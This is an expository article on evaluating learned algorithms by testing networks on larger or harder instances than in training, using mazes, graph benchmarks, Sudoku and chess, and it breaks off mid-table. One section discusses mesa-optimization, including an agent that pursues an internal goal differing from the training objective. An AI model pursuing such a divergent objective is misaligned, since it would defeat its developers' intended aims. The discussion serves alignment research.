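# Testing learned algorithms on instances larger and harder than those in training

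## What the test is and what it is meant to settle

A neural network that solves every problem in its test set may have learned a method that works for all problems of that kind, or only rules that fit problems of the size it trained on. To find out which, researchers train a network on small problems and test it on larger or harder ones. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) trained a network on pictures of 9×9 mazes and tested it on 59×59 mazes. The network had to return a picture of the same size with the route from start to goal marked. With enough computation, it marked the whole route correctly in about 97% of the large mazes.

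These sizes count walls as well as corridors. A 9×9 maze of this kind is a 5×5 grid of cells with room for a wall between neighbours, as Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*. Likewise, a 59×59 maze is a 30×30 grid, so the network went from mazes of 25 cells to mazes of 900.

An instance is one concrete problem, such as one maze with its start and goal. A general procedure is a method that is correct on every instance of the task, given enough time and memory. A heuristic is a rule that gives the right answer on many instances but not all. For example, "keep heading towards the goal and turn only at walls" would solve many small mazes. Memorization means storing the answers to the training instances, or to fragments that recur in them. Search is one kind of general procedure, which explores candidate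 paths or solutions and selects among them by a criterion such as length. Many general procedures, such as long addition, involve no search.

Extrapolation means solving instances larger or harder than any seen in training. The maze experiments go back to *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* by Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), who called it logical extrapolation and hoped to find networks that encode a scalable method instead of a memorized mapping from inputs to outputs. Their mazes are still in use, and *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) takes its test of unfamiliar maze sizes from the same software package. Extrapolation to longer input or output sequences is usually called length generalization. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) states the problem as handling strings of any length after training on a finite sample of bounded length. Maze solving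 can also count as length generalization, because a maze written out as text gets longer as the maze grows, and Cai, Lee and Schwarzschild (2025) include maze navigation among their length-generalization tasks in *Extrapolation by Association*.

### Why a high score on small mazes leaves the question open

The usual way to check a trained network is to test it on held-out data. For the maze network, that would mean fresh 9×9 mazes from the same generator. This test can show whether the network has merely memorized whole mazes with their answers. The training mazes are perfect mazes, meaning that exactly one path joins any two cells. A 5×5 grid admits 557,568,000 perfect mazes, not counting the choice of start and goal, and the training set held 50,000. The generator does not draw them all equally often, but a network that had only memorized its training mazes would still fail on nearly every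 fresh one.

Testing a model on new small mazes cannot show whether it has learned a general procedure or a heuristic that is right on almost all small mazes, because both score close to 100%. The training signal does not favour either one. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Those models may behave very differently on other data, and which one the pipeline returns is in effect arbitrary. The researchers propose stress tests, which evaluate models on inputs designed to expose such differences. Testing on larger instances is one kind of stress test.

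*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of how networks with the same perfect score at the training length can perform differently on longer inputs. The researchers trained small two-layer networks to sort lists of 16 numbers, using the same data in the same order but different initial weights. Every step used new random lists, so the score effectively measured performance on unseen lists. All the networks they compared scored perfectly. They then disabled the second attention layer (attention moves information between positions in a list). Some networks still sorted perfectly, while the accuracy of others fell to almost zero, which showed that the networks had learned two different ways to sort. On longer lists, the networks that relied on both layers still sorted almost without error,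 but those that needed only one layer failed.

The one-layer solutions could not sort even a short run of consecutive integers, a weakness that short random lists seldom reveal. If 16 numbers are drawn from 1 to 512, they lie about 30 apart on average, so close neighbours are uncommon and a network can handle them badly with almost no effect on its score. With 256 numbers, the average gap is about 2 and close neighbours are common. Larger instances can thus expose a faulty rule because they often contain cases that were rare at the training size.

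Small errors also accumulate. A rule that chooses correctly at 99% of junctions gets through five in a row about 95% of the time, and through a hundred about 37%. A rule may have a limited reach as well. No path in a 5×5 grid can visit more than 25 cells, so a rule that only connects cells within 25 steps of each other would do as well on mazes of that size as a rule without that limit.

It is hard to say in advance how much larger the test instances need to be. In a side experiment, Bansal and colleagues trained a maze network with a penalty on running time. It scored above 99% in training and 93.8% on 33×33 mazes, which looks like successful extrapolation, but it solved none of the 59×59 mazes. The complexity of a solution does not predict the outcome either. Gatmiry and colleagues found that more complex solutions coped better with longer lists when the task was sorting, but simpler one-layer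 solutions coped better when the task was finding the smallest number.

Collecting more small instances is a poor substitute for collecting larger ones. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) treats generalization to new inputs separately from generalization to longer inputs. In its theory, which covers transformers with fixed numerical precision, lengthening the training examples can be exponentially more efficient than adding more of them.

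### Three kinds of network

The experiments in this field use networks that accept inputs of more than one size. The maze solvers of Schwarzschild, Bansal and their colleagues are recurrent convolutional networks. A convolutional layer computes a new value for each pixel from that pixel and its immediate neighbours, with the same weights everywhere in the picture, so it fits a picture of any size. "Recurrent" here means that the network applies one block of layers again and again. Bansal and colleagues write the whole network as

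f(x; m) = h(r^m(p(x)))

where x is the maze, p turns it into an array of internal features, r is the repeated block, m is the number of times the block runs, and h converts the final features into the answer. One application of r is an iteration. The networks train with at most 30 iterations, and at test time the experimenter can raise m into the thousands without adding a single weight. An ordinary feed-forward network has separate weights in each layer, so its depth stays where training left it.

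A graph neural network works on a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges. A maze becomes a graph if each cell is a node and each open passage is an edge. Each node has a state, which is a list of numbers. In each round, a node receives a message from every neighbour, pools the messages (for example, by adding them or taking the largest), and computes a new state from the pooled message and its old state. All nodes share the same weights, so one network can run on ten nodes or ten thousand, for any number of rounds. Schwarzschild and colleagues cite an early success from 2018, in which Daniel Selsam and colleagues trained such a network on small constraint problems, where the task is to find values for variables that satisfy a list of conditions. The trained network solved larger problems when it could pass more messages.

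A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, reads a sequence of tokens, which may stand for words, digits or maze coordinates. In each layer, every position collects information from other positions through attention, and the last layer predicts the next token. A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights. NicholasKees and janus (2022) point out in *Searching for Search* that this strictly limits the number of serial steps behind any one prediction, and that a routine needed several times has to be learned separately in several places. Writing out intermediate steps relaxes the limit, since each new token feeds into the next prediction.

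Transformers often do poorly on instances larger than those in training. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) fine-tuned a T5 model (a transformer that maps text to text) on 5×5 grids, the same size as the small mazes above. The model's path accuracy was 0.806 on 5×5 grids and 0.093 on 9×9 grids. The larger mazes are also harder in themselves, which explains part of the drop; a T5 model trained on 9×9 grids reached only 0.537 on them.

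### Why alignment researchers want the test

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. One worry in the field is about what happens inside a trained network. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Training is an optimizer in this sense because it searches through possible weights. If it produces a network that is also an optimizer, they call that network a mesa-optimizer and its internal objective the mesa-objective.

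The mesa-objective need not match the objective used in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and a few red objects that are not doors, the agent may navigate skillfully to a red object instead of a door. A network made of narrow heuristics would be more likely to navigate badly. So it matters whether a network searches and what it searches for.

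*Searching for Searching for Search* describes the hope of finding the search process inside a network and using it to infer the network's goal. Large language models are awkward subjects for a first attempt. NicholasKees and janus suggested training transformers on tasks that seem to require search, such as mazes and chess. In May 2023, tilmanr, rusheb and colleagues proposed doing this with mazes in *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models*. They would train small GPT-2-style transformers to output the shortest path from start to goal. The model would receive each maze as text listing which neighbouring cells connect, followed by the start and goal coordinates. People understand mazes and their solutions thoroughly, and a small model takes little compute to train and is easier to analyse.

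The proposal allowed for three outcomes. The model might memorize its training mazes and generalize poorly, learn heuristics without searching, or learn to search. The group reasoned that a model that searches should be more robust to changes in the test data, and listed changes to try, including larger mazes, mazes with loops, open fields without walls, and mazes from other generators. They also planned to examine the model's internal states, for example by checking whether they already encode later parts of the path. They acknowledged that small models might be incapable of learning search, and that a sophisticated search might be hard to tell from crude heuristics that are good enough for mazes.

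NicholasKees and janus admit that nobody has a firm account of what counts as search. The clear examples generate candidates, evaluate them and use the results to narrow the field, but a person planning a trip mostly reasons about constraints (there must be a flight, so there must be a way to the airport) and never lists complete plans. *Searching for Searching for Search* concludes that looking for search in models may be too conceptually fraught to be worth pursuing. That objection applies to general claims about search in large models. It has less force for mazes, where researchers can write down several candidate algorithms and compare each with what the network does.

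### What a pass may be taken to support

People draw at least three different conclusions when a network succeeds on larger instances: that it did not memorize, that it runs an iterative procedure, and that it searches towards an objective. These conclusions require very different amounts of evidence, and authors do not always say which one they mean. For example, *Reasoning via Video* (2025) reports that a video-generating model fine-tuned only on easy mazes also improved on medium and hard ones, and concludes that the model acquired "a maze-solving strategy that scales" to larger structures. The improvement is evidence against memorization of the easy mazes, but a better heuristic would also have raised the scores.

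The easiest of these claims to support is that the network did not memorize. No stored 9×9 answer fits a 59×59 maze, and success on new small mazes had already made it implausible that the network stored whole mazes. Success on larger mazes is also evidence against it having stored fragments, to the extent that these mazes contain arrangements that never occur in small ones.

The claim that a network has learned an iterative procedure is a stronger one, and the best support for it comes from observing the computation step by step. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained recurrent networks on prefix sums, a task in which each output bit records whether the number of ones so far in the input is odd or even. The networks trained on 32-bit strings and extrapolated to longer ones, but only when they ran for more iterations than in training. The researchers also plotted the output after each iteration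 for one 40-bit string. The early bits settled first and the later ones followed in order, much as in a simple program that reads the string in order and keeps a running total. Accuracy on long strings alone would have been much weaker evidence about the procedure. Even good evidence of iteration is not evidence of search, because this procedure does not compare alternatives.

Alignment researchers care about the claim about search, but a score provides little evidence for or against it. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure, not its input-output behaviour. A bottle cap, for example, reliably keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. Perfect mazes make search even harder to infer from a score, because they have only one path from start to goal and so offer no other paths to compare. In February 2023 a researcher at FAR AI, an AI safety organization,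 examined the network of Bansal and colleagues, hoping to find a mesa-optimizer. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* reports that the network appears to close off dead ends until only the route is left. The researcher calls this "technically a learned optimizer", though one of little use for studying more capable ones. Even that label is generous under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, since closing dead ends does not involve scoring one path against another.

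Researchers have found better evidence of planning by examining a network's internals. The maze study led to work on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. *Pacing Outside the Box* presented a small Sokoban-playing network as the clear example of a mesa-optimizer that the field had lacked. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then traced how such a network builds its plans. It extends path segments forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and prunes the segments that run into obstacles. This network had trained only on 10×10 boards, and to get it to solve a 40×40 level the researchers multiplied the weights that extend its paths by 1.4. So a network can plan, in a fairly demanding sense of the word, and still need adjustment to solve larger instances.

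### How far a pass should move belief

The force of a pass depends on a comparison: how likely was the result if the network runs a general procedure, and how likely was it if the network relies on the rival heuristic? Write G for the procedure and H for the heuristic. Bayes' rule, in terms of odds, is

P(G | pass) / P(H | pass) = [P(G) / P(H)] × [P(pass | G) / P(pass | H)]

The odds after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. On new 9×9 mazes, both hypotheses predict a near-perfect score, so the ratio is about 1 and the score barely changes the odds.

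Suppose the test uses larger mazes and the two hypotheses start out equally likely. For illustration, suppose also that the procedure passes with probability 0.9, which allows for a network that has the right procedure but carries it out imprecisely, and that the heuristic passes with probability 0.05. If the network passes, the likelihood ratio is 18, and belief in the procedure rises from 50% to 18/19, or about 95%. If the heuristic passes with probability 0.3 instead, the ratio is only 3 and belief rises to 75%. The network and its score are the same in both cases. The conclusions differ only because the heuristic's chance of passing differs, and that chance can't be determined from the score.

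The starting odds also matter. Someone who gave the general procedure a 10% chance beforehand would give it 67% after a pass on the stronger test and 25% after a pass on the weaker one. Someone who started at 50% would drop to about 10% after a failure on the stronger test and 12.5% after a failure on the weaker one.

"The heuristic" usually covers many possible rules, and even one that works well on larger instances can weaken the inference from a pass. Suppose that nine tenths of the rival probability belongs to rules that pass 5% of the time, and one tenth to a rule that handles size as well as the general procedure does and passes 90% of the time. Together, the rivals pass with probability 0.135. A pass then raises belief in the general procedure to 87%, instead of the 95% it would reach if every rival passed only 5% of the time. Two thirds of the remaining doubt comes from the one rule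 that handles size well, and a second test at an even larger size would do little to reduce that part.

The same arithmetic explains why the test supports the three conclusions to such different degrees. A network that had only memorized small mazes would almost never pass, so the ratio against memorization is huge. For search, the rival explanations include dead-end filling, which also solves perfect mazes (those without loops) of any size. The ratio against dead-end filling is therefore about 1, however large the mazes get. Mazes with loops can separate the two explanations, because dead-end filling cannot break a loop. Knutson and colleagues found that the accuracy of Bansal and colleagues' network fell steeply when the test mazes contained loops.

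## Choosing what to make larger or harder

An experimenter can change several properties of a problem between training and testing, and each is an axis of difficulty. For mazes and graphs, the axes include the number of cells or nodes, the length of the solution and the number of loops. Loops make a maze harder for the network of Bansal and colleagues even when the grid stays the same size. For games and puzzles, the axes include how many steps a solver has to look ahead and how difficult people find the problem.

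In a few tasks, several axes of size and difficulty increase together. Prefix sums are the clearest case, because each extra bit lengthens the input and adds one more bit that the last output depends on. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples*, provide prefix-sum problems of 52 lengths, from 16 to 512 bits, and call the longer ones harder. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) trains on 32 bits and tests on 512, on the grounds that length directly determines difficulty. In most other tasks, size and the relevant kind of difficulty can change independently.

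### Grid size and path length in mazes

The maze pictures include the gaps between cells, so a lattice with k cells to a side gives a picture 2k − 1 squares wide. The 9×9 training mazes therefore have 25 cells, and the 59×59 mazes have 900. Schwarzschild and colleagues originally tested on 13×13 mazes, which have 49 cells, only about twice as many as in training. The largest mazes that Bansal and colleagues tried were 201×201, with 10,201 cells, about 400 times as many as in training, and their networks still solved them with a high success rate.

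The software behind these experiments generates each maze by depth-first search, moving from cell to cell and removing walls until it has visited every cell. It then picks the start and the goal at random. *DART* (2026) notes that the resulting path lengths are far from uniform. The goal in a 59×59 maze may be only a few cells from the start, so accuracy on "59×59 mazes" is an average over short and long paths. An experimenter can therefore make mazes larger while keeping paths short, but long paths require large mazes, since a path through 25 cells has at most 24 steps.

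Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026) show in *Video Models Reason Early* that grid size can be a misleading measure of difficulty. They gave video-generating models a picture of a grid with a character in the top left cell, a gift in either the far corner or a random cell, and lakes to avoid. They then checked whether the character in the generated video reached the gift without breaking the rules. With the help of a program that screened partly generated videos and kept the most promising, the model Wan2.2-14B solved 7.5% of the corner mazes and 62.2% of the random ones on 8×8 grids. On 10×10 grids, it solved none of the corner mazes and 41.2% of the random ones. They used the models off the shelf, so this was not a test of extrapolation from small training mazes, but the same design would work for one.

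Path length explains the gap. The correlation between path length and success was −0.81 among the 8×8 mazes and −0.79 among the 10×10 mazes. Lake density had almost no correlation with success. The model reliably solved mazes that needed up to nine steps, even on large grids, but solved fewer than 10% of those that needed 13 or more.

When the goal is always in the far corner, a larger grid also means a longer path. If the character cannot move diagonally, the far corner of a k×k grid is at least 2(k − 1) steps away, which is 10 steps on a 6×6 grid, 14 on an 8×8 grid and 18 on a 10×10 grid. Success on the corner mazes fell from 27.5% to 7.5% to zero across these sizes, and an experimenter who had seen only those figures could easily have concluded that the model cannot handle large grids. Newman and colleagues suspect that the videos were too short for long paths. When they let the model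 continue from the last frame of one video into another, its success on paths of 10 to 13 steps rose from 16% to 67%.

On 4×4 grids, path length did not correlate with success because the model solved nearly every maze. Path length mattered only once some paths were long enough to cause failures. If success stays flat as one measure of size or difficulty increases, the test may therefore just have stopped too early.

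### Larger graphs that are no deeper

Instances can also grow without their solutions getting any longer, as in CLRS-30, a benchmark that Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2022) introduced in *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark*. It covers 30 algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*, ranging from sorting and string matching to shortest paths and convex hulls. The researchers started with 94 algorithms and data structures and dropped, among others, those for NP-hard problems (which have no known efficient exact method), because they wanted reliable correct answers for large inputs.

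CLRS-30 represents every task as a graph. In sorting, for example, each element of the list is a node. A network trains on 1,000 runs of an algorithm with 16 nodes and is tested on 32 runs with 64 nodes. The network that did best at 16 nodes scored above 90% on nearly all the tasks at that size, but averaged 45% at 64 nodes. A different network had the best average at 64 nodes, 51%.

According to *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues, 2022), most of the graph tasks use random graphs in which any two nodes have a 50% chance of sharing an edge. The distances between nodes follow from that probability. The estimate below is a new calculation that neither paper reports.

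Two nodes are more than two steps apart if no edge joins them and they have no neighbour in common. The first condition holds with probability 0.5. Any given third node is a neighbour of both with probability 0.25, so none of the other n − 2 nodes is a common neighbour with probability 0.75^(n−2). A graph with n nodes has C(n,2) = n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs more than two steps apart is

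C(n,2) × 0.5 × 0.75^(n−2)

This comes to about 1.07 for n = 16 and about 0.00002 for n = 64. A typical training graph therefore has about one such pair among its 120, while fewer than one test graph in 50,000 has any. The test graphs have four times as many nodes but are, if anything, shallower, and even larger graphs from the same generator would be shallower still.

This matters most for breadth-first search, which visits nodes in order of their distance from a starting node. A network that could pass information only two steps could handle almost every 64-node test graph. Mahdavi and colleagues report a score of 100% for a message-passing network on this task, after enlarging the training set to 100,000 graphs. The same kind of network scored only 25% on depth-first search, which follows one route as far as it can before turning back. In graphs this dense, the search nearly always finds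 another unvisited neighbour, so the route runs through almost all the nodes and gets about four times as long when the graph has four times as many nodes. The contrast fits the idea that the network can handle larger graphs but not longer sequences of steps, but depth-first search also depends on the numbering of the nodes, which the benchmark encodes differently at different sizes. The two-step estimate does not carry over directly to shortest paths with random edge weights, because the route with the lowest total weight may use more edges than a direct one.

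The larger graphs also have more neighbours per node, with an average of 31.5 in a 64-node graph compared with 7.5 in a 16-node graph. A network that fails on the larger graphs may be failing because each node receives about four times as many messages.

Lowering the edge probability as the graph grows removes this side effect. *GraphUniverse* (Van Langendonck, Miolane and colleagues, 2025) describes a graph generator that does this. The user chooses an average number of neighbours d, and for a graph of n nodes the software scales the edge probabilities so that they average d/(n − 1). With d = 7.5 and 64 nodes, the probability is about 0.12. By the same calculation as before, about 733 of the 2,016 pairs of nodes are then more than two steps apart. *SALSA-CLRS* (2023) makes a similar change to the benchmark itself, cutting the edge probability to just above the minimum that keeps the graph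 connected. It also adds two other types of sparse graph, one of which is planar, meaning that it can be drawn on a page without crossing edges.

### The Bridges task

In the Bridges task of CLRS-30, the network has to find every edge whose removal would cut a connected part of the graph in two. Mahdavi and colleagues built a hybrid of two graph networks that scored 98.69% on the larger test graphs, which made the task look solved. They report that scores on this task started at about 72%.

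They then found that most bridges in the test graphs were in chains of nodes that dangled from a single well-connected part. To check whether the network could detect any other kind of bridge, they generated 1,000 pairs of graphs, each with two densely connected communities. In one graph of each pair, a single edge joined the communities, so that edge was a bridge. The other graph had a second edge between the communities, so the first edge was no longer a bridge. The network succeeded on a pair only if it classified the first edge correctly in both graphs. Random guessing would succeed on 25% of the pairs, but the network succeeded on only seven, or 0.7%.

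A score so far below chance suggests that the network follows a consistent rule, since a network that gives the same answer for both graphs gets every pair wrong. Marking an edge as a bridge only if it belongs to a dangling chain would account for both results. Changing the arrangement of the edges exposed this rule, but testing on 640 nodes instead of 64 would not have, because the rule works at any size as long as the generator keeps producing dangling chains.

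### Harder puzzles of the same size

Some problems come in only one size. A chessboard always has 64 squares, so Schwarzschild and colleagues varied the difficulty of the position. Their puzzles come from Lichess, a free chess website, and each has a unique best move according to a strong chess program. Lichess rates puzzles much as it rates players. A puzzle's rating rises when people fail to solve it and falls when they succeed, until it settles after hundreds or thousands of attempts. In their first experiments, the researchers trained on 600,000 puzzles rated below 1,385 and tested on 100,000 rated higher. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* instead trains on puzzles rated below 1,600 and tests on those rated from 1,600 to 2,000.

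A puzzle may have a high human rating because the solver has to look many moves ahead, or because the right move looks unnatural to people, which may not make it harder for a network. The network also only has to mark the first move, and it may identify a promising one without computing the moves that follow. Accuracy on highly rated puzzles is therefore indirect evidence about look-ahead.

Researchers usually rate a Sudoku puzzle's difficulty by the number of times a computer program has to backtrack, or undo a guess that led to a contradiction, while solving it. A rating of zero means that simple deduction from the rules is enough (*Diffusion as a Training Curriculum for Timestep-Free Iterative Reasoning*, 2026). *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* trains on 40,000 puzzles that need fewer than 38 backtracks, the 80th percentile of its dataset, and tests on 10,000 that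 need more. This counts as extrapolation because the test puzzles are harder than any in training, even though the grid stays at 9×9.

The number of backtracks measures how hard a puzzle is for one solver, but a network may work quite differently. The network in *Equilibrium Reasoners* (2026) solved some puzzles with extremely high difficulty ratings and failed on some with lower ratings.

A more direct way to vary depth is to use a task with an explicit number of steps. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) uses Conway's Game of Life, in which each square of a grid turns on or off according to a fixed rule about its neighbours. The network receives a starting pattern and a number k, and has to return the pattern after k steps. Raising k adds steps without enlarging the grid. The network returned exactly the right pattern in 66.1% of cases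 within the training range and averaged 65.8% over the tests outside that range, which included up to 10 extra steps.

### Why Sudoku-Extreme and Maze-Hard scores are a different test

Two of the best-known recent results on puzzles come from small recurrent networks. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced HRM, which has two recurrent modules, one of which updates more slowly than the other. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaced them with a single two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). Such models are usually tested on Sudoku-Extreme, which contains very hard 9×9 Sudokus, and Maze-Hard, which contains 30×30 mazes. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports that HRM scored 55.0% on Sudoku-Extreme and 74.5% on Maze-Hard, while TRM's best scores were 87.4% and 85.3%. By September 2026, Shakhvalieva and colleagues had reached 98.4% on Sudoku-Extreme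 and 84.7% on Maze-Hard.

HRM's training and test instances are of the same size and difficulty, so these scores do not show that it learned a general procedure, although Wang and colleagues describe it as an advance towards "universal computation". The training set for Sudoku-Extreme has 1,000 puzzles, each in about 1,000 reshuffled versions, and the test set has about 423,000 other 9×9 puzzles. Maze-Hard has 1,000 training mazes and 1,000 test mazes, and the shortest path in each is longer than 110 steps. Each maze is a 30×30 grid that includes the walls, and the network receives one token for each of the 900 squares. These mazes are therefore much smaller than the 59×59 mazes of Bansal and colleagues, which have 900 cells not counting the walls.

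The scores show that a small network can learn a difficult task from few examples. A feed-forward network of the same size as HRM scored zero on both benchmarks. As with new 9×9 mazes, however, high scores could come from either a general procedure or a heuristic that works only on instances like those in training.

The TRM variant with the best Sudoku score cannot run on larger grids, because it moves information between squares with a matrix that has one row and one column for each of the 81 squares. A 16×16 Sudoku has 256 squares and uses seven symbols that never occur in a 9×9 puzzle. The variant that uses attention has no such fixed matrix, but it scored lower, at 74.7% on Sudoku-Extreme.

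Shakhvalieva and colleagues kept the standard splits for these two benchmarks and added other tasks to measure extrapolation. In one of them, the network is given the numbers in an arithmetic expression and its final value, and has to fill in the missing operators. The final values ran from 0 to 101 in training and from 102 to 201 in the harder test. TRM scored 98.8% on new expressions within the training range and 36.2% beyond it. The researchers' own network scored 96.3% within the range and 71.2% beyond it. When they changed only how far the training signal travelled back through the network's iterations, one version scored 99.6% within the range and 17.9% beyond it, so choosing among these three networks by their scores within the range would have selected the one that extrapolated worst.

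The older protocol is still in use. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (October 2026) evaluates on Sudoku-Extreme and Maze-Hard in the standard way and adds Maze-Unique, a set of perfect mazes, so that each maze has only one correct answer.

### Easier and smaller instances

A general procedure should also work on instances easier than those in training, but HRM does not always do so. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) gave an HRM trained on Sudoku-Extreme almost complete grids, with only one row or even one square left blank. The network often found the right answer within its first few rounds of computation and then changed it to a wrong one. It kept its answer stable on only about 75% of these puzzles. On a few puzzles with a single digit missing, it was wrong from beginning to end. Nothing in its design forces it to copy the digits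 already in the grid, so it can get those wrong too.

Ren and Liu attribute the failures on easy puzzles to the training set, which contains only very hard puzzles, so the network is rarely trained to leave a nearly finished grid alone. They made an easier copy of each training puzzle by filling in a random share of the blanks, and trained a new network on both versions. The failures disappeared, and accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 55.0% to 59.9%.

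Failures on very easy instances are easier to interpret than failures on large ones. A network that has learned the right procedure may still fail on a huge maze because it ran for too few iterations or because small numerical errors built up. Neither explanation applies to a Sudoku with one blank square, so failing on one is strong evidence that the network as a whole does not carry out a general procedure, although it may still contain useful parts of one. The part missing from HRM seems to be the ability to stop.

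Testing on smaller instances also helps explain a failure on larger ones. If accuracy drops on both smaller and larger instances, the network probably depends on the training size. If it drops only on larger ones, a limit on computation or precision becomes more plausible. For a network trained on 9×9 mazes, this would mean testing on 5×5, 7×7 and 59×59 mazes, including some large ones with the goal right next to the start.

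### A procedure for choosing the axes

Experimenters should choose what to make larger or harder based on the heuristics they want to rule out. For each heuristic, they need a change to the instances that would make it fail while a general procedure kept working. For example, a rule that connects cells only up to 25 steps apart fails on longer paths, but not on a larger grid whose paths are still short. A rule that looks for dangling chains fails when there are bridges between communities, but adding nodes alone does not make it fail.

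The next step is to measure the candidate properties in both the training and test sets, because generators tend to change several at once. In the standard CLRS-30 graphs, the number of nodes and the average number of neighbours both increase about fourfold from training to test, while the greatest distance between nodes hardly changes. Readers would learn more from a table of these three figures than from the words "four times larger".

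An experimenter can change one property at a time. For mazes, *Equilibrium Reasoners* uses a method that makes this easy. It draws a start and a goal at random, computes the shortest path between them, and keeps the pair only if the path length falls in the desired range. An experimenter could use it to enlarge the grid from 9×9 to 59×59 while keeping every path to 24 steps or fewer, and then lengthen the paths on the 59×59 grid. Testing path length alone at the training grid size requires leaving the longest paths out of the training set. For example, a network could train on 9×9 mazes with paths of up to 12 steps and be tested on 9×9 mazes with paths of 13 to 24 steps.

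Mahdavi and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on nine graph algorithms. They used graphs in which every node has the same number of neighbours, so that they could set size and density separately. In the first test, the graphs grew from 16 to 32 nodes and each node kept four neighbours. In the second, the graphs stayed at 32 nodes and the number of neighbours rose from four to eight. In the third, both changed. The table gives the percentage of graphs on which the network got every node right for four of the algorithms, and the average across all nine.

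| Algorithm | Larger | Denser | Larger and denser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 97.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Depth-first search | 3.7 | 81.6 | 0.1 |
| Minimum spanning tree (Prim's algorithm) | 53.2 | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| Strongly connected components | 64.4 | 75.6 | 65.6 |
| Average of nine algorithms | 50.8 | 57.8 | 45.2 |

Performance on depth-first search fell mainly when the graphs got larger, while performance on finding a minimum spanning tree (the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects all the nodes) fell mainly when the graphs got denser. The averages for the two kinds of change are only seven points apart, so they don't show this difference.

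The near-perfect result for breadth-first search again needs to be checked against depth, the number of steps the search takes. With four neighbours per node, at most 1 + 4 + 12 = 17 nodes lie within two steps of the start, so the search needs at least three steps to cover a 32-node graph but may need only two for a 16-node graph. Even sparse random graphs get deeper very slowly as they grow. Chains, grids or mazes are better for experiments that need long solutions.

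Size and density should be tested together as well as separately, because the separate scores do not predict the joint result. If the two caused failures independently, the network would solve about 49% of the graphs that are both larger and denser when finding strongly connected components (groups of nodes that can all reach one another along directed edges), and about 3% when running depth-first search. The actual figures were 66% and 0.1%. Part of the discrepancy may come from the design, since the networks in the density test had trained on 32-node graphs and the others on 16-node graphs. Using the same trained network in all three tests would remove this difference.

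Van Langendonck and colleagues found that the effect of a shift in graph properties depended strongly on the network's training graphs, as well as on its architecture. It is therefore worth repeating at least the most important comparison with a second training set, such as one with sparser graphs.

Experimenters should report results separately for each axis, giving accuracy at every value tested and the values of the other properties. For example, the video model of Newman and colleagues is better described as "solves paths of up to nine steps on grids up to 10×10, and fewer than a tenth of those with 13 or more steps" than as "fails on 10×10 grids", because the next experimenter can test the first description.

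## Choosing training instances that determine the procedure

The choice of training instances decides how many rivals to the intended procedure a network could learn without making a single training error.

Mahdavi and colleagues give the example of breadth-first and depth-first search, which both record a parent for each node, the neighbour from which the search reached it. In a tree (a connected graph without loops), only one route leads from the start to any given node, so both searches record the same parents. If all the training graphs are trees, nothing in the data shows which search the network should learn. On a triangle, the recorded parents differ. Starting from corner A, breadth-first search reaches B and C directly and records A as the parent of both. Depth-first search goes from A to B and then to C, so it records B as the parent of C.

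The training mazes of Bansal and colleagues are perfect mazes, which are trees. Only one path connects any two points, so breadth-first search, depth-first search and dead-end filling all return the same path. When a network trained on these mazes fails on a maze with loops, only training mazes with loops could have corrected the mistake.

Some rival procedures give different answers from the intended one on small instances that the training set lacks, and adding those instances rules them out. Others give the same answers as the intended procedure on every instance of the training size. For example, a rule that connects cells only up to 25 steps apart is correct on every 5×5 maze, so training on more 5×5 mazes can't rule it out. In such cases the experimenter has to train on larger instances, or rely on the architecture and the training objective to favour the general procedure.

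The standard graphs in CLRS-30 leave such gaps. Mahdavi and colleagues trained several architectures to find articulation points, the nodes whose removal would split a connected part of a graph. All of them scored 100% on new graphs like those in training, but between 69% and 88% on the benchmark's larger test graphs. The researchers point out that random graphs of the same size and density are very similar, so a great many are needed to cover the unusual cases.

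### Shortest paths from a handful of small graphs

For at least one task, a few tiny graphs provably suffice. The task is to find the distance from a source node to the other nodes of a graph whose edges have weights, or lengths. The Bellman-Ford algorithm starts with a distance of 0 at the source and a very large number everywhere else. It then repeats one update at every node v:

new distance of v = min over u of (old distance of u + weight of the edge between u and v)

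Here u ranges over v and its neighbours. The weight from v to itself is 0, so a node can keep its old distance. As an example, suppose a graph has a source s and three other nodes, a, b and c. The edge weights are 4 for s–a, 1 for s–b, 2 for a–b, 1 for a–c and 5 for b–c, and 100 serves as the very large number.

| Step | s | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
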